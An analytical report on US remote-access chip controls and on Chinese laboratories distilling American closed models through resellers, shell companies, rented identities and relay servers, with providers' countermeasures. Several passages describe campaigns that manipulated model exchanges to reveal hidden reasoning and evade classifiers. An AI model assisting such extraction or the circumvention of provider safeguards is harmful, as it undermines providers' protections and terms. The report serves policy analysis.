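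BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule makes the supply of chips, and any later change in their use, depend on who will use their computing power, but it doesn't forbid renting outright.

A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS sets the limit at 12 million total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP per chip. The abandoned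 AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence.

BIS adds up the computing power that covered customers receive across linked data centres, which share resources and workloads as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit simply by dividing a customer's work between buildings. If two linked centres each give Chinese companies the use of 400 H100s, the total is 800 and the rule applies. If the centres operate separately, each is below the limit.

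A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the rule applies based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The rule also covers access through an intermediary (National Law Review, 2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers need a licence even when someone else uses the computing power to train a model for a Chinese company. Data centres must therefore find out who their customers really are, as banks do under automatic reporting. If a centre can't or won't provide enough information, its supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

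The obligation continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it didn't import the chips itself.

To curb smuggling, BIS also now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Shipments to buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports them every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

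Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Suppliers have until 21 December 2026 to complete shipments already on their way when the rule took effect, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. BIS has therefore restricted rental, manufacturing abroad and a major smuggling route all at once, whereas Congress restricted methamphetamine ingredients one form at a time.

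### What the rule leaves open

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. A developer could also rent from several unconnected centres, each below the limit. This arrangement would suit small experiments and answering users' requests better than a large training run, which needs many chips working together. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users. A social media company could claim this exemption for some of its chips and secretly use them to train a language model.

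BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to cloud services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't define "significant" computing power for existing data centres, or identify the prohibition they would break by continuing without a licence. Operators that do so risk "future export restrictions", which matter only to those that expect to buy more American chips.

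BIS could also approve many of the applications. It will review them case by case, and the rule lists no factors for deciding on remote access. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all, because President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang a week after the rule's release. Huang had stepped down as chief executive during a scandal over chip diversion and espionage. But BIS can put pressure on governments as well as companies. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), it may impose import restrictions or tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

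### How developers and data centres responded

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, relies heavily on rented chips. It has released a major model about every six months. Anonymous sources familiar with the company told Reuters that this interval could double or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

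Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, which relays the Reuters report. It also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Moving to Europe would avoid only some of the restrictions. European data centres can still import chips without the special licence now needed for imports to Indonesia and its neighbours, but the limit on remote access also applies in Europe, so they need a licence to serve Moonshot on a large scale.

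Chinese chips fall outside the remote-access rule, but there aren't enough of them. According to the same Reuters report, capacity in China couldn't fully replace what Moonshot rents abroad. Moonshot may buy more Chinese chips, but if Huawei's production doesn't grow, other Chinese developers will get fewer, and Moonshot's switch will hardly change the national total.

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, and DeepSeek have each worked with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that developers already used to domestic hardware would have a head start. But one source said the new computing restrictions could delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from its planned November release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't have caused much of the delay before then, which the source attributed partly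 to safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claims can match models three or four times the size.

The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that several data-centre operators were trying to sell capacity to American buyers. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. The decline began in October, before BIS issued the rule, and the price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, so the rule explains at most part of the fall. If American developers take over the capacity, the rule will increase their computing power as well as reduce China's.

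Some operators may find it hard to wait for a licence. The investment bank Natixis cites a model in which a cluster financed mainly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its costs. It estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand is linked to China, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Banks are asking data centres who uses their chips, according to UDN's *川普收緊晶片出口管制！亞洲資料中心消化算力 找美買家*. These checks may help enforcement, as similar ones seem to have limited the rerouting of European goods to Russia.

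The net effect depends on how much computing power developers can replace. Suppose the rule removed all 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts as useful for the most advanced models, and developers replaced a quarter with smuggled or domestic chips that work equally well. Their total would fall by 25%, from 3.6 million to 2.7 million. If BIS licensed half the rented capacity and developers replaced a quarter of the rest, the total would fall by 12.5%. The loss may also shrink over time if the rule leads Chinese companies to invest more in domestic chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks China's industry could eventually become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

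### Substitutes or complements?

Chip controls may also affect how much Chinese developers distil American models. A developer that loses chips will distil more if chips and distillation are substitutes, and less if they are complements, because each is then more useful with the other. The diversion ratio, which is the share of lost chip use that reappears as distillation, is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

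In November 2026, NDTV published a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review presents distillation as a way to offset the chip controls. A former Alibaba engineer said that a Chinese team can have an American model answer a difficult question once, then reuse the answer for training. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, an existing Alibaba model.

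Such a project saves chips in two ways. The American provider's chips generate the answers, and the researchers start from a finished model instead of training one from scratch. But the review doesn't show that the chip controls caused Chinese researchers to distil more. Distillation is common in countries without chip restrictions, and the Chinese government encourages it partly so that factories can run smaller, cheaper models. The government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

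The Institute for Progress has estimated how much distillation offsets the shortage. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's finding that America's 16-fold advantage in computing power for training should put its models about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, which would therefore offset half the disadvantage. But better algorithms, data or engineering could also narrow the gap, as could smuggled or rented chips that the estimate missed. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor.

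If Anthropic is right that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, the two are complements. The company has long supported export controls and gave no figure for the chips required, but there is a good technical reason to think its claim is right. A developer needs few chips to collect a rival model's answers, but many to train a large model on them. It needs still more if it uses the rival's model to create reinforcement learning tasks, because its own model must then attempt each task, often many times.

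Both views can be right for different developers. A university team that adapts an existing model can use answers from American models in place of chips it doesn't have. A company building a model with 3 trillion parameters, like GLM-5.5, needs chips for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Distilled answers are most useful in post-training, which improves the model's performance on particular tasks. They can make that stage cheaper, but they don't replace pretraining. Chan similarly told VOA that measures against distillation would slow updates to existing models sooner, while limits on remote computing would mainly affect the pretraining of new flagships.

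The two views make different predictions if enforcement tightens only one channel:

| What enforcement tightens | If they are substitutes | If they are complements |
|---|---|---|
| Only chips | Developers query closed models more and recover part of the loss | Developers query closed models less because they can train on fewer answers |
| Only distillation | Developers seek more chips to produce their own training data | Developers want fewer chips because each improves their models less |

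If chips and distillation are substitutes, tightening restrictions on both has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, because developers can't switch from one to the other. If they are complements, tightening restrictions on one already makes the other less useful, so the second restriction adds less.

The large distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came after more than three years of chip controls, as one would expect if developers were training on other models' answers to make up for a shortage of chips. But China's supply of smuggled and rented chips had also been growing, so developers may have distilled more because they had more chips to train with.

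The November rule offers a better test because it affects some developers more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than developers that use a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips in China. After February 2027, Moonshot and Alibaba's queries to closed models should rise relative to those of the other developers if distillation is a substitute for chips, and fall if it is a complement. Researchers would need query records from several providers and would have to allow for the providers' efforts to block distillation during the same months.

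## Access to closed models: bans, resellers and borrowed identities

American AI providers have tightened their restrictions on Chinese users several times since September 2025, but many Chinese users still reach closed models. Some of their methods are clearly responses to a particular restriction. For example, brokers began paying Indonesians to verify Claude accounts after Anthropic started asking for identity documents. But resold access is far cheaper than buying from the provider, so the resale market would probably have grown even without the restrictions. Most of its visible customers are programmers, not laboratories collecting training data.

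### Regional and ownership rules

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. According to Zilan Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, a new customer needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported region, wherever the company operates. Until then, a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary could buy access directly.

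Other providers are less strict. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (July 2026) reports that Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI excludes China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. The Financial Times found that both providers had supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A Chinese company that lost Claude in 2025 could therefore still buy a competing closed model openly, much as tax evaders could still use havens that had signed no treaty.

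Individuals could buy access from resellers. Qian, in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, described a market on the shopping site Taobao in 2025, before Anthropic introduced identity checks. At first, sellers mainly sold accounts. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, transfer stations became common later and offered start-ups and other professional users a more reliable service. A transfer station receives requests from a customer's software and forwards them to the provider through its own pool of accounts.

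### The disclosures of February 2026

In its February statement, Anthropic gave separate figures for the three laboratories it accused. An exchange is one prompt and one answer.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools |

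MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for about 1%, though some of its exchanges may have been unusually valuable. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade responses against a set of criteria, and those grades can serve as scores in reinforcement learning.

The laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That reseller mixed the laboratories' prompts with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot. The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so losing one did little to slow a laboratory, especially as a new account replaced it.

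Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these attributions without the account records.

Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The company was responding to a better model rather than a ban, so this wasn't displacement, but it does indicate how easily a laboratory can switch between models once its accounts and software are in place.

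OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the memo's claim that Chinese companies used "networks of unauthorised resellers" and third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI also said that over the previous year these companies had gone from mainly collecting models' written reasoning to also using models to generate new training data, cleaning the results and training their own models to prefer better answers. A developer that processes its data this way may need fewer exchanges to gain the same capability, so counting exchanges could understate the transfer.

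On the same day, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

### Identity checks and suspensions

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to go this far. Anthropic checked only people who used certain features or whose accounts looked suspicious.

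Two larger interruptions followed in June. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

On 12 November Anthropic introduced another policy based on where users live and who owns their companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified them with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude.

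### The American advisory and China's reply

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six are the three laboratories that Anthropic had already named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

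According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over the providers' own services, cloud companies, third-party aggregators that automatically obscure data about the user, and transfer stations. If a provider blocks one route, software automatically sends the requests through another. The companies therefore had alternatives ready before they needed them. The diversion ratio for any single route could be close to one if the others had spare capacity and the provider didn't block them too.

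Two of the agencies' allegations suggest that the bans of early 2026 didn't keep laboratories out for long. The agencies allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Fable 5 came out in June, four months after Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot. If the allegation is true, Moonshot had either regained access to Claude or obtained the data from someone who had access.

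The advisory also contains at least one mistake or ambiguity. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, so using it wouldn't have required an OpenAI account.

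China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had claimed that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

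The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they complain of evaded regional restrictions and broken terms of use. The ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address these complaints. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence for its accusations.

Anthropic made its largest known accusation that same month. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Economist, reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of using Claude 151 million times through a pool of 5,000 accounts. That is about 30,000 uses per account, more than 40 times the average in the February campaigns. If the two figures measure the same thing, Alibaba used Claude more than nine times as much as the February campaigns did, through about a fifth as many accounts, so counting banned accounts would make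 its campaign look smaller.

### What resellers charge

Providers bill software developers by the token. Qian found that transfer stations usually charged one yuan (about 15 cents at late-2026 exchange rates) for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic. Some charged 10% of the official price or less.

Resellers can sell this cheaply partly because they get their own access at a discount. They collect free trial credit, buy other people's unused allowances and split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some accounts may be paid for with stolen cards, although Qian couldn't establish how many.

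Customers may also get a worse model than they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 unofficial services and found signs that some had substituted a different model. Qian cites one case from the audit in which a service claiming to offer Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the official version. Substitution is a serious problem for a laboratory that wants to copy a particular model, because the answers may have come from a much weaker one. The American agencies report that Chinese companies check the quality of answers to detect providers' countermeasures, and the same checks might catch a dishonest reseller.

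Resellers' prices don't appear to have risen much during 2026. Qian described discounts of up to 90% in May, and the Korean columnist 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, still put the price at 10% of the official one in October. If identity checks had made access scarce, resellers should have been able to charge more. They may have kept prices down by substituting weaker models more often, but nobody seems to have run the same quality tests before and after April.

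### Thousands of relays

Team Cymru, an internet security company, searched for the servers that run transfer stations. It confirmed 10,867 over eight days and later more than 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*. The market did not necessarily grow sevenfold, since a longer search would find more servers even if nobody opened a new one.

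The servers were spread across 457 networks, and no company hosted more than about 11% of them. Most ran one of two free programs by the same developer, which makes opening a transfer station easy. According to Qian, most people in the trade handle only one or two steps, such as supplying accounts, running servers or finding customers. A provider can shut down one operator, but the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours.

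Team Cymru also examined the traffic of 304 relays in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them over eight days in late August, sending about 14 terabytes and receiving more than 7. Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic, uploading 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4.

The researchers couldn't read the prompts or answers, so they couldn't confirm that anyone was distilling Claude. Uploads were 58 times as large as downloads, which is consistent with large-scale automated use but also with ordinary programming, because coding assistants often send long files and earlier messages with each request. A laboratory collecting long answers would normally download more. But one that used Claude to grade its own model's work, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, would also upload a lot of text and download little.

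### Shell companies and borrowed identities

In October 2026, The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported that, according to one occupant of a Beijing office building, six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which relays a Korean account of that report, adds that some resellers had set up shell companies in South-East Asia, the Middle East and the United States. These companies signed business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that also offers Claude.

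A shell company may be more valuable to a reseller than thousands of personal accounts, because a business contract normally allows much heavier use. The company also costs more to replace. None of these reports gives the number of such contracts or the amount of traffic through them.

Individual accounts can rely on borrowed identities. In December 2026 the journalist Francis Cheng reported in ChinaTalk that Chinese resellers were travelling around Indonesia to recruit people who would open and verify Claude accounts for customers in China. One 24-year-old earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for registering an account and buying a subscription with a card the brokers supplied. She never learned who would use the account. A student who had recruited about 20 people kept a little over $1 for each completed job, and the recruit received a little less than $2.

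The buyer pays much more than customers of transfer stations did, since they bought tokens at a large discount. In November, one online shop charged $20 for identity verification, plus $180 a month for Claude Max, the subscription for heavy users. That is roughly the official price of a Max plan, which Qian had put at $200 in May.

The effect of an identity check depends on how long the verified account lasts. A $20 fee adds about 67 cents a day if the account lasts a month, but $10 a day if Anthropic bans it after two days, and the reseller then has to find another person. One seller warned customers that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after verification and that they wouldn't get a refund. Cheng found no data on how long rented accounts usually last.

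The brokers could clearly enter the Claude trade without building a new network, because they already had people willing to lend their identities. Some brokers knew people who had done the same work for cryptocurrency exchanges. A man travelling with one group of recruiters wrote on X that "they" had been in the same village the year before, doing this for the exchange Bybit. In 2019 a buyer in Beijing paid about $90 for someone else's identity documents. By 2024 recruits in Indonesia were being offered less than $2 to complete a check, but this was a worker's pay rather than a customer's price, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

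### Buying other people's conversations

A laboratory can also collect a closed model's answers without querying it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. Those people may have used legitimate accounts, so the provider wouldn't necessarily see anything suspicious.

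A transfer station can easily sell logs because every prompt and answer passes through its servers. Logs from coding assistants are especially useful for training, since they contain real engineering problems and often show whether the user accepted the solution. Some Chinese developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit from the logs and offer cheap tokens only to attract customers. She found collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin on a public website, but couldn't verify that resellers were systematically recording and selling conversations.

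Purchased logs are an imperfect substitute for direct queries. The laboratory can't choose the questions, many will be repetitive, and some answers may come from a different model that the reseller substituted. But the logs contain tasks that people wanted done, which a laboratory might struggle to invent. If a ban moves a laboratory from direct queries to purchased logs, its query count falls to zero, but its capability transfer falls by a smaller, unknown amount.

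### Programmers and laboratories

The largest group of visible customers is people who want to use the models at work. Qian lists students, professors, technology workers and hobbyists. One of Cheng's sources, Xiaopai Liu, runs a small company that makes an AI image generator and needs six or seven Claude Max accounts for his own work. He judges a model by how often he has to step in. At one point, he had about five problems a week that an OpenAI model couldn't solve, compared with usually one for Claude.

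If Liu loses his accounts, he writes software more slowly, but rival laboratories may not lose any training data. A provider could therefore ban thousands of customers like him and hardly reduce capability transfer, while missing a single laboratory that collected most of that month's data.

Laboratory employees also use the models for ordinary programming. The American agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to write and check its internal software. This might speed up MiniMax's research without giving it any answers to train on. Counting all of a laboratory's use as distillation would therefore overstate how much training data it gathered, although help with engineering does transfer some capability in the broad sense.

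The two groups can't be separated completely. Ordinary customers' requests make a laboratory's activity harder to detect, and their conversations may become its training data. In the online discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, one user of these services described an implicit bargain in which customers let their data be used for distillation in return for cheap access.

### Displacement or growth?

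Qian argues that each restriction produced a new way around it. The order of events fits her argument, but the evidence is much better for some restrictions than for others:

| Restriction | Later development | Case for displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's action against VPN users | At least one user moved to a transfer station | Direct, but from one person |
| Ownership rule, September 2025 | Resellers signed contracts through foreign shell companies | Plausible, but no starting date |
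| Bans reported in February 2026 | Moonshot allegedly obtained data from Fable 5 | Suggests renewed or continued access, route unknown |
| Identity checks, April 2026 | Brokers paid Indonesians to pass them | Strong |
| OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba users, June 2026 | Anthropic accused Alibaba in September | Weak, as its use of Claude may have begun earlier |

The evidence that identity checks cause displacement is strong, because without the checks nobody would need to pay a stranger to pass them. On 8 November an Indonesian publication counted 28 offers from 16 online sellers to help with Claude's checks. But these sellers may have restored access for only some of the users whom the checks excluded, so even here the diversion ratio is unknown.

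The VPN case comes from the user who described the bargain over data. He said transfer stations became his "lifeline" after Anthropic began cracking down on VPN users. Another participant asked whether he would really pay full price if Anthropic let him. That question applies to the whole market, because a customer who came for the discount would have used a transfer station even without the crackdown, and his use shouldn't count as displacement.

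Demand for closed models was also rising for reasons unrelated to enforcement, such as better coding assistants. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that cryptocurrency payments from suspected Chinese-linked wallets rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, couldn't confirm the cause. Its data cover part of the trade, because only 40 of the 100 services it surveyed accepted cryptocurrency. Still, a rise after a product launch looks more like growth in demand than a response to a ban.

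Location data are similarly ambiguous. Singapore, where Claude is available, had the world's highest use per person in April 2026. Some of those users were probably in China and connecting through Singapore, much as European goods appeared to go to Armenia but stayed in Russia. But Singapore is a rich city with many technology companies, so its own residents could account for much of the total.

The suspension of Fable and Mythos in June could have provided better evidence, because the Commerce Department's decision wasn't a response to a change in any one laboratory's use. If other providers saw a sudden rise in suspicious queries that month and a fall in July, they could reasonably estimate how much activity had moved to them, provided they excluded ordinary users who had also lost access. No provider appears to have published such a comparison.

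### Signs of weaker demand

Repeated bans may be persuading some customers to stop buying Claude accounts. Liu estimates that he has lost nearly 20 accounts. For a while he replaced each one, because Claude solved problems that he thought even a programmer earning about $7,500 a month could not solve. Then Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and it found the cause of a fault in his system that Claude had failed to explain. He has since added three Gemini accounts and told Cheng that if he loses another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini instead.

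The bans alone hadn't changed his mind, so the arrival of a good alternative probably mattered more. His demand for closed American models isn't falling, even if his demand for Claude is. A laboratory could likewise switch to a different teacher model.

Other customers keep trying to get access and fail. After Anthropic banned two of his accounts, Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid a reseller about $190 for a Claude Max account. Someone had already changed the password, and he never got in. He was still waiting for his refund when he spoke to Cheng.

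## Whether the distillation crackdown has slowed Chinese developers

American providers' measures against distillation probably slowed at least two Chinese developers in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Moonshot, has reportedly replaced some of what it lost by training on other American models. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has measured how much total capability transfer fell.

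### Late models and new teachers

The main evidence is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, carried by The Business Times, which partly attributes the delay of Z.AI's flagship, GLM-5.5, to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy.

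Moonshot could have both switched teacher models and slowed down. It would not have slowed if Google's and Meta's models had been equally useful and switching had taken no time or resources, and it would have lost everything it used to get from OpenAI and Anthropic if it had found no substitute. The account implies something in between, with a diversion ratio above zero but less value recovered than lost. The slowdown could also come mostly from the time and resources spent switching, in which case it may fade.

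Some of the switch may not be displacement. The same person said that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made them attractive, and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon only eight days before the report. Moonshot might have wanted answers from a strong new model even with full access to Claude. Google is also not a new target for the industry as a whole, since the NSA, CISA and the FBI list Gemini among the models that Chinese companies have distilled since late 2024.

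The claims in the report differ in how much support they have:

| Claim | Who made it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Two people | – |
| Safeguards were part of the reason | One of the two | A much larger model, unfamiliar chips |
| Safeguards slowed Moonshot | One person | Ordinary research problems |
| Moonshot turned to Google and Meta | The same person | Better models from both companies |

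Outsiders can confirm that GLM-5.5 had not come out by 26 November, but not why. Someone close to a late project may prefer to blame American safeguards rather than the company's own engineers. The claim about Google and Meta is a little more credible, because it doesn't flatter Moonshot and could expose the company to penalties. But a source "familiar with" a company could be an investor or a supplier as well as an employee. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. Many other outlets repeated the story, but their reports add no independent confirmation.

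There were other reasons for GLM-5.5 to be late. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4. Constantin adds that Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Such chips have caused delays before. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a release in August 2025 after failing to train the model on Huawei's hardware.

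Moonshot hadn't missed a release date. It released Kimi K3 in July, so at its usual interval of six months, its next major model would be due in January 2027. The estimate that Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027 assumes that Moonshot loses its overseas computing power, so it doesn't measure the delay caused by the safeguards.

### What the providers changed

Many closed models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers hide most of it from users. Distillers want this reasoning because it gives the model they are training the intermediate steps and corrected mistakes as well as the result. In February 2026 Anthropic was still developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers, and by October it had several in place.

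The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of defence. Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning records between accounts. It runs a two-stage classifier, a program that recognises and blocks attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. It also bans persistent abusers, caps their usage and bills them for blocked queries. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that bans sometimes come less than two hours after a campaign starts, and that billing began on 24 September.

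Billing for blocked queries makes extraction more expensive. When one attempt in 20 succeeds, a distiller would pay for 20 queries per success if Anthropic charged for blocked attempts, instead of one if they were free.

OpenAI tightened its protections after a campaign that began in the first week of July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to reveal protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into stored conversations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, with peaks on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were connected,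 and it noted that the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

OpenAI then strengthened the separation between different customers' reasoning records, added checks to hold back output that might expose reasoning, and worked with outside services to shut down accounts that had used those services to reach its models. It still has to give partner-hosted copies of its models the same protections as its own service. Until then, those copies could be an easier route to the same models.

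Google's models have some defenses too. In early July, independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the three companies acknowledged the findings, the researchers could no longer repeat their attacks. If Moonshot is distilling Gemini, it may therefore have to rely on visible answers, which would fit the claim that its work has slowed.

### A fall of 90 to 99%

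Anthropic said on 12 October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning than before. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

This is the best available figure for the targeted channel, and a reduction of that size would be large even if Anthropic had overestimated it. But Anthropic took the measurement itself, and only on its own platform. As KultureGeek points out, the figure doesn't prove that distillers have given up or aren't using other providers. It also includes only the extraction that the classifier recognises, so if a distiller finds a method that the classifier misses, the measured amount falls even though the true amount does not.

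The figure covers only reasoning, which is part of what developers can learn from Claude. They can still train on finished code or have Claude grade their own models' work. They also keep whatever they collected before October, which could be a great deal after the summer's campaigns.

Diminishing returns further reduce the loss. On the invented curve used earlier to illustrate them, a developer that would have collected 151 million exchanges, as Alibaba allegedly did, keeps 69% of its gain if it collects 90% fewer and 38% if it collects 99% fewer. The real curve may differ, and may be steeper for reasoning than for ordinary answers. Even so, cutting the data by 90% would probably reduce what the student model learns by less than 90%.

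Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from malicious networks. Much of that traffic may have come from programmers who used the same networks but weren't training models.

### From 16 million exchanges to nearly 200 million

In February, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three laboratories. In September it accused seven, and its largest counts are much higher:

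| Laboratory | February | September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12 million, in 14 days of July |

These three counts add up to more than 186 million, and the other four laboratories bring the total closer to 200 million. That is about twelve times the February figure, but extraction didn't necessarily grow twelvefold.

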